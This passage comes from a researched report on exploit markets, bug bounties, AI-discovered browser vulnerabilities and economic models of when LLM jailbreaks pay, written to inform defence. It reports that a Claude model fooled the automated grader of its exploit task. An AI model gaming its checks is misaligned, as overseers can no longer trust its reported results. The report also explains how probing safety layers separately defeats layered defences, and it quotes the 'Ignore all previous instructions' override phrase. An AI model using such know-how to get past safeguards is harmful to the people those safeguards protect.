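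Attackers also moved to other products. Business software and equipment accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, a record share. Many of these flaws were in firewalls and similar devices, where simple mistakes in checking input or permissions were common and security software often can't run. We would expect this shift if browsers had become relatively expensive to attack, but a company's firewall is also worth more to a spy than one employee's browser. Companies that sell spyware to governments kept developing exploits for phones and browsers, and in 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to them and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

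### Contest prizes

At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began in 2007, contestants attack up-to-date software in front of judges for cash. In 2009 they broke Safari, Firefox and Internet Explorer, earning $5,000 per flaw, but nobody broke Chrome. Charlie Miller, who won a prize for breaking Safari, told an interviewer that he had a Chrome bug but didn't know how to exploit it because of the sandbox. Nobody broke Chrome in 2010 or 2011 either, even though Google offered an extra $20,000 in 2011.

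In March 2012, the French exploit company VUPEN broke Chrome at Pwn2Own. Two researchers also broke it that week at Google's rival contest, winning $60,000 each. One of them chained six bugs. In 2013, a team won $100,000 at Pwn2Own for a full break of Chrome.

The early contests are probably the best public evidence that Chrome's sandbox made the browser harder to attack. Contestants could choose among several browsers at the same event for similar prize money, and they attacked the others instead of Chrome. But Chrome was also new and had few users, so fewer people had studied it.

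Later prizes are harder to interpret, because the organisers and sponsors set them. In 2021 a team won $100,000 for taking over the renderer in Chrome and Edge without escaping the sandbox. In 2024 the same kind of result earned $42,500. Chrome's renderer is unlikely to have become less than half as hard to attack. When someone claims a prize, it shows that the exploit was worth making for that much money plus the publicity. If nobody claims it, the exploit might have been too hard, or somebody else might have been paying more.

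### Broker price lists

Brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them, mostly to governments. Before a few brokers began publishing price lists, the main public source of prices was a list that the journalist Andy Greenberg compiled from people in the trade for the *Forbes* article *Shopping for Zero-Days* (2012). Zerodium, a broker set up by VUPEN's founder, published its first list in 2015. Crowdfense, a competitor based in the United Arab Emirates, published a new one in 2024.

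| Year | Source | Top price for a Chrome exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Greenberg | $200,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium | $80,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $500,000 |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $3 million |

Between 2015 and 2024, the top advertised price rose by a factor of more than 37. But the 2015 price was less than half of what Greenberg had reported three years earlier, and Chrome had certainly not become easier to break, so prices from different sources can't be on the same scale. The advertised prices are also maximums. A broker can offer less for an unreliable exploit, and listing a high price publicly advertises the broker at little cost.

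Even accurate prices would reflect demand as well as difficulty. If a Chrome exploit chain becomes twice as hard to build, fewer people will have one to sell and the price will rise. The price will also rise if ten more governments decide to buy spyware. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many exploits are sold, because greater difficulty should reduce sales and greater demand should increase them. Brokers keep their sales secret, so the closest substitute is the number of exploits that defenders catch. The low browser count in 2025 suggests greater difficulty, while the growth of the spyware companies suggests greater demand. Both have probably raised prices, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

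Prices can also fall. In May 2020, Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two or three months, including sandbox escapes and attacks on Safari, because it had received too many. Apple's sandbox was still in place, but researchers had become better at escaping it, or more of them had started trying.

### Bounties

Bounties are better documented because browser makers publish what they pay for bug reports. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or about $1,160 each. Mozilla paid $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, at a standard rate of $3,000 each. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities patched in Chrome during that period and 24% of those patched in Firefox.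 Each programme cost about as much as employing one extra security engineer, who would have been very unlikely to find that many flaws.

A bounty indicates what a browser maker must pay someone willing to report flaws to the company. A bounty hunter often needs to show only that a flaw exists, and can discuss it afterwards, whereas a broker usually wants a reliable exploit that is kept secret. Bounties are therefore lower than broker prices for reasons other than difficulty.

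Changes within one programme are easier to interpret, and Google's Chrome programme changed sharply in 2026. By March, Google had received more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025, because AI had made them easy to produce. It then cut the base reward for a memory error to $500, the same as when the programme started in 2010. Researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of their previous size, according to SecurityWeek. A full exploit chain could still earn up to $250,000.

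Google partly reversed the cuts in October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the base reward rose to $2,000. A flaw that lets an attacker write to memory in a controlled way can now earn up to $20,000 in the browser, graphics or network process, and up to $8,000 in the renderer. A bypass of the V8 sandbox earns a flat $5,000.

These rates show how containment affects the value of a bug. Single flaws became so plentiful that Google could pay very little for them, while it still valued a complete chain at up to 500 times the spring base rate. But Google chose these figures, and the $250,000 for a chain has not changed since 2024, so it can't be used to judge whether a chain became easier to build in 2026. According to TechRadar, Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers across all its products in 2025, up more than 40% in a year, and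 expected to pay more in 2026 despite the smaller rewards.

### Whether the market drove the design

The dates don't give much support to the idea that browser makers built sandboxes because exploits were selling for so much. Chrome came out in 2008, its bounty programme began in 2010, and Zerodium published its first prices in 2015. Some trade in exploits did exist before Chrome. Mozilla had been paying $500 for serious bugs since 2004, and in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), Miller described selling a Linux exploit to a US government agency for $50,000. But the team that designed Chrome's sandbox wrote about malicious websites, unpatched browsers and how cheaply an attacker could attract visitors.

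For later layers of defense, Google similarly built the design first and then used rewards to test it. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* records that Google announced rewards for breaking the V8 sandbox in 2024 and revised them that November. Google also offers $250,128 to anyone who can defeat MiraclePtr.

The exploit market seems to have developed alongside the new browser architecture more than it caused that architecture. Private demand may have had some influence that doesn't show in the public dates. Attacks certainly influenced the design, because Chrome's engineers used data on real exploits and reported bugs to decide what to protect next. Sandboxes also created a new product for the market, the sandbox escape, which brokers now list separately.

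### How long a zero-day lasts

The price of an exploit also depends on how long it will work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, analyzes data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group held between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit and the vulnerability behind it remained secret for 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. The group typically took 22 days to write an exploit after finding the vulnerability.

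In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including many in Chrome and Firefox, and estimated that two parties independently find 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. The samples probably explain much of the difference. A group that trades in secrets has reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while bounty hunters often search the same code with the same tools.

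RAND's figures cover many kinds of software and come from a single group, so they don't give the lifespan of a browser exploit. In a browser that updates every week, a programmer may also break an exploit by changing the surrounding code without knowing that the flaw is there.

### Whether fixing bugs uses up the supply

These rediscovery rates matter to an older dispute about whether finding and fixing bugs is worthwhile. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, argued that the benefit might be small. A published patch shows attackers how to attack people who haven't installed it, which is a harm worth accepting if attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves. But if software contains a very large number of flaws, an attacker will probably find a different one next, and the patch will have exposed slow updaters for little benefit. Rescorla looked for a decline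 in the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in several operating systems, which would suggest that the supply was shrinking, and found no clear evidence of one.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD back to the version that introduced each one. Over seven and a half years, 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since the first version in the study, and the rate at which people found these old flaws fell significantly. The supply of flaws in the old code seemed to be shrinking, though slowly. Half of the old flaws eventually found had survived for at least 2.6 years.

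This is the better test, because it separates old code from new. But the researchers couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and a fall in discoveries may only mean that bug hunters had moved on. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful. Browsers constantly gain new features, so their makers could remove the flaws in old code while adding new ones.

### AI-found bugs in 2026

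In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a subsequent test of whether the model could turn such flaws into attacks. The researchers gave it a virtual machine and the bugs it had reported, and asked for an exploit that would read a secret file and write a copy elsewhere. They ran the test about 350 times, with various hints. The model also found ways to fool the automated check of its work, so the researchers repeatedly tightened it.

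Claude succeeded with only two of the bugs. One was in Firefox's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a web page. A shortcut in Firefox let a function from one WebAssembly program be used in place of another function without checking that both expected the same kind of data. Claude used the mismatch to treat memory addresses as numbers and numbers as addresses, which eventually let it read and write anywhere in the process's memory.

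The exploit worked only in a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine that lacked the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections. Claude had completed roughly the first stage of an exploit chain, and in a real browser the sandbox would still have confined the exploit. Five other Claude models failed to get this far.

Mozilla then gained access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the newly found flaws had remained in the code for 15 years and another for 20, despite human searching.

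The number of security fixes in Chrome rose in the same way. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google (2026) listed 370 more fixes in its July update to Chrome 151, and Markovic counted 230 in September. The later drop could mean that the supply of bugs is shrinking, but Google was also moving to more frequent releases, and nobody outside the company knows how much computing power it used for each search.

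Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thinks the supply of bugs will run out. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that's right, there may be no class of flaws that only later models will discover.

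A good test would be to have a different model search the same code later. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports roughly this kind of result from November. OpenAI's model found 81 flaws after Mozilla and Anthropic had searched for months. That is fewer than 271 but not close to zero, and some of the flaws may have been in new code.

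AI affects both sides of Rescorla's argument. Attackers and defenders who run similar models over the same code will probably find the same flaws more often, so each fix should be more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have also found. But AI also makes published fixes more dangerous, as a Proofpoint researcher suspected after the BlueMoon attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured this for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 in computing costs each.

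### Whether containment still held

Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview supports containment. Mozilla had the model look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox and let it rewrite the code inside, as an attacker who had taken over the sandboxed process could. The model found several escapes. But the logs also record repeated attempts to tamper with the templates that JavaScript objects inherit from, a method human researchers had used in earlier years. These attempts all failed because Mozilla had responded to the researchers' reports by making the templates unchangeable by default, instead of fixing each bug separately.

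Models can now build complete chains, though. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased model that produced five attack chains against widely used software. One opened the calculator on a Mac within seconds of Chrome loading a page. It needed four flaws: two to take over the renderer, one to reveal the browser process's memory layout, and one to run code in that process. Another, against Safari, let a malicious site read data from other sites where the user was signed in, such as a bank.

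Anthropic reported 62 serious flaws to Google, including 13 sandbox escapes, and Google had fixed all of them by Chrome 156 in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) points out that outsiders can check the patches but not how much of the work humans did. Anthropic says only that the model needed little human involvement.

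The best public figures on cost come from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW researchers and a team of AI agents built a full Chrome exploit chain in August for about $40,000 in AI charges. Google paid them $250,000 for it. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, the same job would have taken four people six to nine months. At $15,000 per person per month, that would cost $360,000 to $540,000.

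The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. The $40,000 excludes the researchers' pay, and they had already spent two months on an earlier chain, from which they presumably learned a good deal. Even so, the cost seems to have fallen by a large factor. Containment still worked as its designers intended, since XBOW's chain needed three flaws in sequence and the attacker had to pay for all of them, but each flaw had become much cheaper.

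Criminals and spies can make the same savings. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with help from AI, and says it may have prevented a wide-scale attack. Chrome's security team has responded to the large number of bugs partly by looking for further architectural changes that make common kinds of bug rarer and less harmful, according to Chromium.

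Epoch AI's experiment also shows how an attacker can reuse one flaw to get past a layer of defence repeatedly. In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used a published fix to gain control of memory inside Firefox, but the browser's other protections still stopped it from reading the user's files. The model got past them by adding further stages to the attack. Ament and colleagues found that all the attacks on the most recent versions used a second, unreported flaw. The model could combine this flaw with each new published fix, so it had to do the hard work of defeating the other protections only once. Mozilla patched the second flaw on 27 October.

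The $1,000 figure therefore covers only the last step. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about the same on Chrome but never broke it. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Two months earlier, XBOW had broken Chrome for less than half as much in AI charges, with experienced researchers directing one of OpenAI's models.

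## Economic models of the attacker's decision

XBOW's researchers spent about $40,000 in AI charges on breaking Chrome. Whether a cost like that deters a criminal depends on how much the exploit would earn and how often the criminal could use it. Researchers have modelled this decision since about 2000, mostly with thieves and ordinary software in mind, and their reasoning applies to jailbreaks with few changes.

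### Cost to break

Cryptographers judge a cipher by what an adversary would have to spend to break it. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed judging software the same way. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. If most people would need a million dollars to break a system but one specialist could do it for $10,000, its cost to break is $10,000.

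Schechter also suggested a way to measure the cost of breaking a system. A company offers a reward for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward has a reason to look for one, and to report it rather than sell it to a criminal who offers less. Once the reports stop, the company can claim that breaking its system costs at least as much as the reward. To avoid overpaying, it can start with a low reward and raise it gradually, because a tester who holds out for more may lose the reward to someone else.

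The claim fails if reports keep coming. The large number of Chrome bugs reported to Google in 2026 put an upper limit on the cost of finding a single flaw, but no lower limit. For AI models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) now estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, had already explained why fixing flaws one at a time does little to raise this cost. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says Brian will find 100,000 bugs in a year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. On Anderson's own assumptions the figures should be 10,000 and 1%,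 which strengthens his point. If Brian fixes 1% of the bugs, Paddy's expected search rises from 1,000 hours to about 1,010.

Brian would do better to remove a whole class of bugs. Anderson's example is a new compiler that eliminates half of the dangerous bugs, which would make Paddy search twice as long. Brian could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly, though Anderson doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience to developers. Seven years later, Chrome's division into a renderer and a kernel was a step in that direction.

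### Attacks that scale and attacks on chosen targets

A system that is cheap to break won't necessarily be attacked. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the fact that most of the internet's two billion users ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm. Security experts' traditional model of one attacker who tries everything against one victim can't apply to every user, because users would outnumber even two million attackers 1,000 to one. Attackers therefore have to choose their targets, and those who want money need their average gain to exceed their average cost, counting failed attempts.

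In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) compared scalable attacks with targeted ones. He calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* notes. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Herley pointed out that scalable attacks reach vastly more people.

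A targeted attacker therefore has to earn far more from each victim and identify in advance who is worth the effort. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible. According to Herley's 2010 paper, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. But this concentration also means that a targeted attacker will ignore nearly everyone else.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that a weakness that looks alarming in isolation can be unprofitable to exploit at scale. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield.

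Finding profitable victims is also hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and an attacker has to be right once in 20 attempts to cover costs. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. After breaking in, the attacker still has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so someone with stolen passwords needs "money mules", who receive the money and forward it by an irreversible route. Herley thinks the shortage of mules limits this business more than the shortage of passwords.

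A universal jailbreak usually scales because reusing it takes little effort, while a narrow one takes new work for each question. A prompt injection on a popular web page also scales, but one written for a particular executive's inbox has to earn back its cost from a single victim. In either case, a criminal still needs a way to profit. Someone who uses a model to write a convincing phishing email still needs a victim who falls for it and a mule to move the money.

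### When a jailbreak pays

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. For a hosted model, it helps to separate the quantities the provider can influence.

Suppose an attacker spends F to find a jailbreak and can use it n times before the provider patches it. Each use succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth v. Each use also costs c in model charges and labour. With probability d, the provider detects the use and closes the account, which costs a to replace. The attack pays if:

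n(pv − c − da) > F

The part in brackets is the average profit from one use. As an invented example, suppose a jailbreak works 75% of the time and each success is worth $1, perhaps as a small contribution to a fraud. Each use then brings in 75 cents on average and costs 5 cents to run. If the provider catches 2% of uses and a new account costs $20, lost accounts add an average of 40 cents per use, which leaves a profit of 30 cents. The attacker breaks even after 1,000 uses if finding the jailbreak cost $300, or after 50,000 if it cost $15,000.

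With the other numbers unchanged, the value of a success makes an enormous difference:

| Value of a success | Average profit per use | Uses to recover $300 | Uses to recover $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.30 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| $10 | $7.05 | 43 | 2,128 |
| $1,000 | $749.55 | 1 | 21 |
| $100,000 | $74,999.55 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, small changes to the cost of each use do more than a large change in the cost of discovery. If the jailbreak costs fifty times as much to find, the attacker needs fifty times as many uses to break even, which may be possible with a popular model. But if the provider catches 3.5% of uses instead of 2%, the profit per use falls to zero, and no number of uses will recover the cost of discovery. Raising the cost of a new account from $20 to $35 has the same effect, as does cutting the jailbreak's success rate from 75% to 45%. Herley similarly suggests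 that even a small charge per message would stop spam from scaling.

The provider also affects how many times an attacker can use an exploit. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models a thief who uses one secret exploit on victim after victim. Each theft has some chance of exposing the exploit, after which the manufacturer patches it. If that chance is one in 1,000, the exploit lasts for 1,000 thefts on average. Its total value to the thief is the expected profit from one theft, after allowing for punishment, divided by the chance of exposure. Doubling the chance of exposure therefore halves the exploit's value.

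In the $1 example, the attacker would lose about 1,000 accounts over 50,000 uses, and each detection would give the provider a record of the jailbreak. If only one detection in 100 led to a patch, the jailbreak would last for about 5,000 uses and earn the attacker $1,500, before subtracting the cost of finding it. That would cover a $300 search but not a $15,000 one, so a high cost of discovery is much more useful to a provider that also patches quickly.

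Resale spreads the cost over more people. Someone who spent $15,000 on a jailbreak could sell it to 1,000 customers for $20 each, and each customer would need only 67 uses to recover the price. Together they would still need 67,000 uses, so resale doesn't help if the provider patches the jailbreak after 5,000. Its main advantage is that no one person needs to have $15,000 worth of fraud to commit.

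### Which attackers higher costs deter

Higher costs should deter people who make a little money from each of many uses, such as ordinary fraudsters and the resellers who supply them, because they have to recover their spending before the provider notices.

Jailbreak prices won't deter an attacker who values a single success at $100,000 unless they rise far beyond $15,000. In the example, one use is worth about $75,000 on average, so even a $50,000 jailbreak would be a good investment. Such attackers include a thief targeting one rich victim and a spy agency that wants one particular secret.

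Some people would value a success highly but can't afford the attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on novices with less than $30,000 to spend. It measures the burden of safeguards in time. A developer first pays skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they take. The developer then adds time for the accounts the testers would have lost, and estimates how long novices would be willing to spend on a harmful project.

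Suppose a project would take 100 days with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards adds 50 more. The safeguards then stop people who would have given up between day 100 and day 150. They don't stop anyone more patient, and people who would have given up sooner would not have finished even without the safeguards. The value of the safeguards therefore depends on how many people would give up in that interval. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate this number, though they acknowledge that the results would be highly uncertain.

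A shared jailbreak can remove most of those 50 days at once, because the novice no longer has to find it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the hypothetical developer therefore offers a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This is close to Schechter's reward scheme, with the reward based on what novices, the buyers the developer most wants to outbid, might pay.

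### When layers multiply

Providers can make successful attacks harder to find by adding layers of defense, but how much each layer helps depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose a harmful request has to get past the model's refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 10% of attempts, independently of the others. All three miss only one attempt in 1,000, so an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked will need about 1,000 tries on average. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise this to 10,000.

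If the attacker can test each layer alone, the work falls to about 30 tries. The attacker should beat the first layer in about ten tries, then keep that part of the prompt and spend about ten more on each of the others. A fourth layer then adds only ten tries. Similarly, a three-digit combination lock has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can hear each dial click at the right number needs to try at most 30 positions.

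*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) derives both results for cyberattacks in general. Its formula for attackers who learn gives 27 because it counts only failed tries. The equations also imply that the best design depends on the kind of attacker. If the attacker sees only the joint result, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks are much better than one layer that misses 1%. The single layer is better when the attacker can test layers separately, since it takes about 100 tries to beat.

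A provider therefore has a reason to make all its refusals look alike, though this may be difficult. For example, if an output classifier cuts off an answer that the model has already begun, the attacker learns that the request got past the earlier layers. The attacker also has to be able to combine the parts, and a disguise that fools the input classifier may also prevent the model from understanding the question.

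Attempts are cheap unless the provider detects them. At the 45 cents per use in the earlier example, 1,000 attempts cost $450 and 30 cost $13.50, not counting the time spent thinking of them. If failed attempts are easier to spot and the provider closes the account in 20% of those cases, each attempt costs $4.05, and the totals rise to $4,050 and $121.50.

Lohn shows how effective detection can be even against attackers who learn. In his example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 undetected is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would roughly double that chance, while doubling either the number of defences or the detection rate would cut it to around one in 100 million.

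These odds depend on what happens after detection. Lohn assumes that the defender removes the attacker and repairs every defence the attacker broke. A provider that closes an account but leaves the jailbreak working has done only half of this. The attacker can open another account for $20 and continue with what they have learned.

### Layers that share a weakness

Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates how much this assumption can lower the combined rate. If five safety techniques each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all five will fail together only once in ten billion times.

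Software engineers have long had reason to doubt such figures. They tried to make programs more reliable by developing several versions of each one, hoping that the versions would rarely fail together. This helped, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found that the versions can't be assumed to fail independently and that the real level of dependence is hard to measure. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) wrote that the same issue needed to be better understood in security, since engineers had mostly studied redundancy as protection against physical faults.

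A small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of layering. Suppose the three layers still miss 10% of attempts each, but 2% of all attempts take a form that none of them detects. Even if the layers' other failures are independent, the attacker needs about 49 tries instead of 1,000. A fourth layer with the same blind spot raises this only to about 50. Someone who tested each layer separately would still measure a 10% miss rate and might never notice the shared weakness.

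*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of a seven-layer jailbreak defence. In all 15 pairs of layers that the researchers could compare, attempts that got past one layer were more likely to get past the other, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Attacks also got past the whole set more often than they would have if the layers failed independently. But almost all of these associations disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers may not share a specific weakness, and some attacks may just be better than others. If so, the designer can't fix the problem by replacing one of two similar layers, and the attacker can still reuse the better attacks.

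Using different models for different layers may help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Layers that work in different ways seem more promising. For example, an identity check on new accounts doesn't depend on how anyone words a prompt.

### Switching to a weaker target

An attacker may pass up a profitable attack because another is more profitable. Suppose a jailbreak for one company's model costs $15,000 to find and a jailbreak for a rival's model costs $300. Each would last for 60,000 uses at 30 cents' profit per use, earning $18,000 before the cost of finding it. The attacker would clear $3,000 from the first jailbreak and $17,700 from the second, and will choose the second.

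Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, call this kind of situation a "weakest target" game, in which each defender mainly needs to be harder to attack than somebody else. Schechter and Smith reach a similar conclusion about thieves who work through a list of victims. An organisation gains by being last on the list, because the manufacturer may have patched the exploit before the thief gets there. Schechter and Smith also found that sharing information about attacks protects other victims and makes the organisation that shares it less attractive to rob.

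If the rival's less protected model is just as capable, the attacker does the same harm to the public with it, and the first company has protected little except its reputation. But suppose the rival's model is less capable, so that a success with it is worth only 60 cents. The profit per use then falls to zero, and the attacker goes back to the $15,000 jailbreak. The value of a success in the break-even formula should therefore be the gain over the attacker's next-best option, which may be an open model with no provider monitoring its use.

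Attackers who target the users of a browser or an AI agent care how many people use it, whereas a jailbreaker wants only the model's help. Carlini and colleagues point out that software with 10,000 users is cheaper to exploit than software with ten million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Criminals have therefore tended to attack popular products even when obscure ones had weaker defences. Someone writing a prompt injection faces the same choice between a widely used agent with strong defences and a little-used one with weak defences.

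### Who bears the cost of weak defences

Defenders respond to incentives as well. Anderson compared countries' rules for disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, which eventually led to epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively. In *The Threat*, Anderson traces such failures to arrangements in which one party guards a system and another bears the loss when it fails.

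With jailbreaks, the provider controls the safeguards, but the victims of a resulting fraud or cyberattack may not even be its customers. The provider also pays for the classifiers, and their false positives annoy its users. If it follows only its financial interest, it will therefore tend to choose safeguards that cost less to break than the public would want, though lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity can shift some of the harm back to it. Prompt injection gives the provider a stronger commercial reason to act, because the person harmed is a customer who can leave.

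### What the model leaves out

The break-even formula applies to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues deliberately exclude states and attackers with other motives, such as the curiosity behind early internet attacks and the ideology of the hackers who defaced the US Justice Department's website in 1996. Terrorists don't need a profit either, and Schechter and Smith add that terrorists probably feel they have less to lose if caught. The formula could include such attackers by giving success a very large value, but nobody knows what number to use.

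Curious hobbyists also help attackers who want money. A fraudster who copies a jailbreak that a hobbyist worked out as a puzzle and posted online spends almost nothing on discovery. In the $1 example, each use then earns the fraudster 30 cents until the provider patches the jailbreak. Making discovery harder for the hobbyist helps only if the puzzle becomes too tedious to finish.

The formula also treats the cost of discovery as fixed, while AI has been reducing it. If the cost of a search falls from $15,000 to $1,500, the attacker breaks even after 5,000 uses instead of 50,000. AI can also lower the cost of choosing and exploiting victims, which weakens Herley's distinction between attacks that reach many people and attacks tailored to a few. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million Enron emails for passwords. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found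 just over 300, with just under 70% precision. A language model found over 600 with more than 95% precision, but this cost $60 to $100 even with the cheapest suitable models. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password sold for more than about 40 cents.

In May 2025 the researchers thought their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that this wouldn't last. They cited estimates that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. If a model can read a stranger's public posts for a fraction of a cent, it might even become profitable to find out the names of a million people's dogs.

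Most seriously, the formula counts the attacker's profit but omits the harm to everyone else. A provider can tolerate a thousand small frauds while it works on a patch, but some harms take only one successful attack. Clymer and colleagues' approach relies on having time to respond. In their simulation, the risk does not become unacceptable until three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices still need a long time to carry out their plans. The developer has promised to act within a month, so it can improve the safeguards or restrict access in time. A month would be too slow if a jailbroken model could take someone from a first question to large-scale harm in a few days, a case that Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

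## Where the comparison between browsers and models holds and where it fails

The same arithmetic can describe a browser exploit and a jailbreak, but the same defences may not work against both. Some security researchers think AI companies are repeating mistakes that software makers made decades ago, while others think experience with software is a poor guide to models.

### The case for the comparison

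Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare searching for jailbreaks to searching for zero-days. In both cases the attacker needs only one opening, and finding it takes far less effort than building a defence. They also compare prompt injection to memory errors, because both let an attacker supply data that the system treats as instructions. For example, they say the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. OpenAI then trained its models to give developers' instructions priority, but jailbreakers continued to exploit the confusion between data and instructions with other wordings.

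A third comparison is with the internet's routing system, whose designers added security late. Developers likewise do most safety training after a model has learned from huge amounts of text. The model therefore understands many more kinds of input than the safety training covers, and people have bypassed that training by translating or encoding forbidden requests. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers change the design itself, just as programmers can prevent memory errors by switching to a memory-safe language.

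Browsers and models both accept input from strangers, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Users of both also dislike security measures that get in their way. Chrome's designers left known gaps to avoid breaking websites, and Anthropic says the classifier it trained to block the Amazon researchers' technique also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Most browser patches don't interfere with legitimate use in this way.

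*The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, a company newsletter by projectvail, argues that operating systems, email and the web all began with little security and gained more as people came to depend on them, so AI should too. The pattern is real, but email is a less reassuring example than it seems. Spam filters have to judge what a message means, much as safety classifiers do, and although they have improved for decades, the BlueMoon attackers could still begin their attack with an email.

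### Fixing a bug and fixing a model

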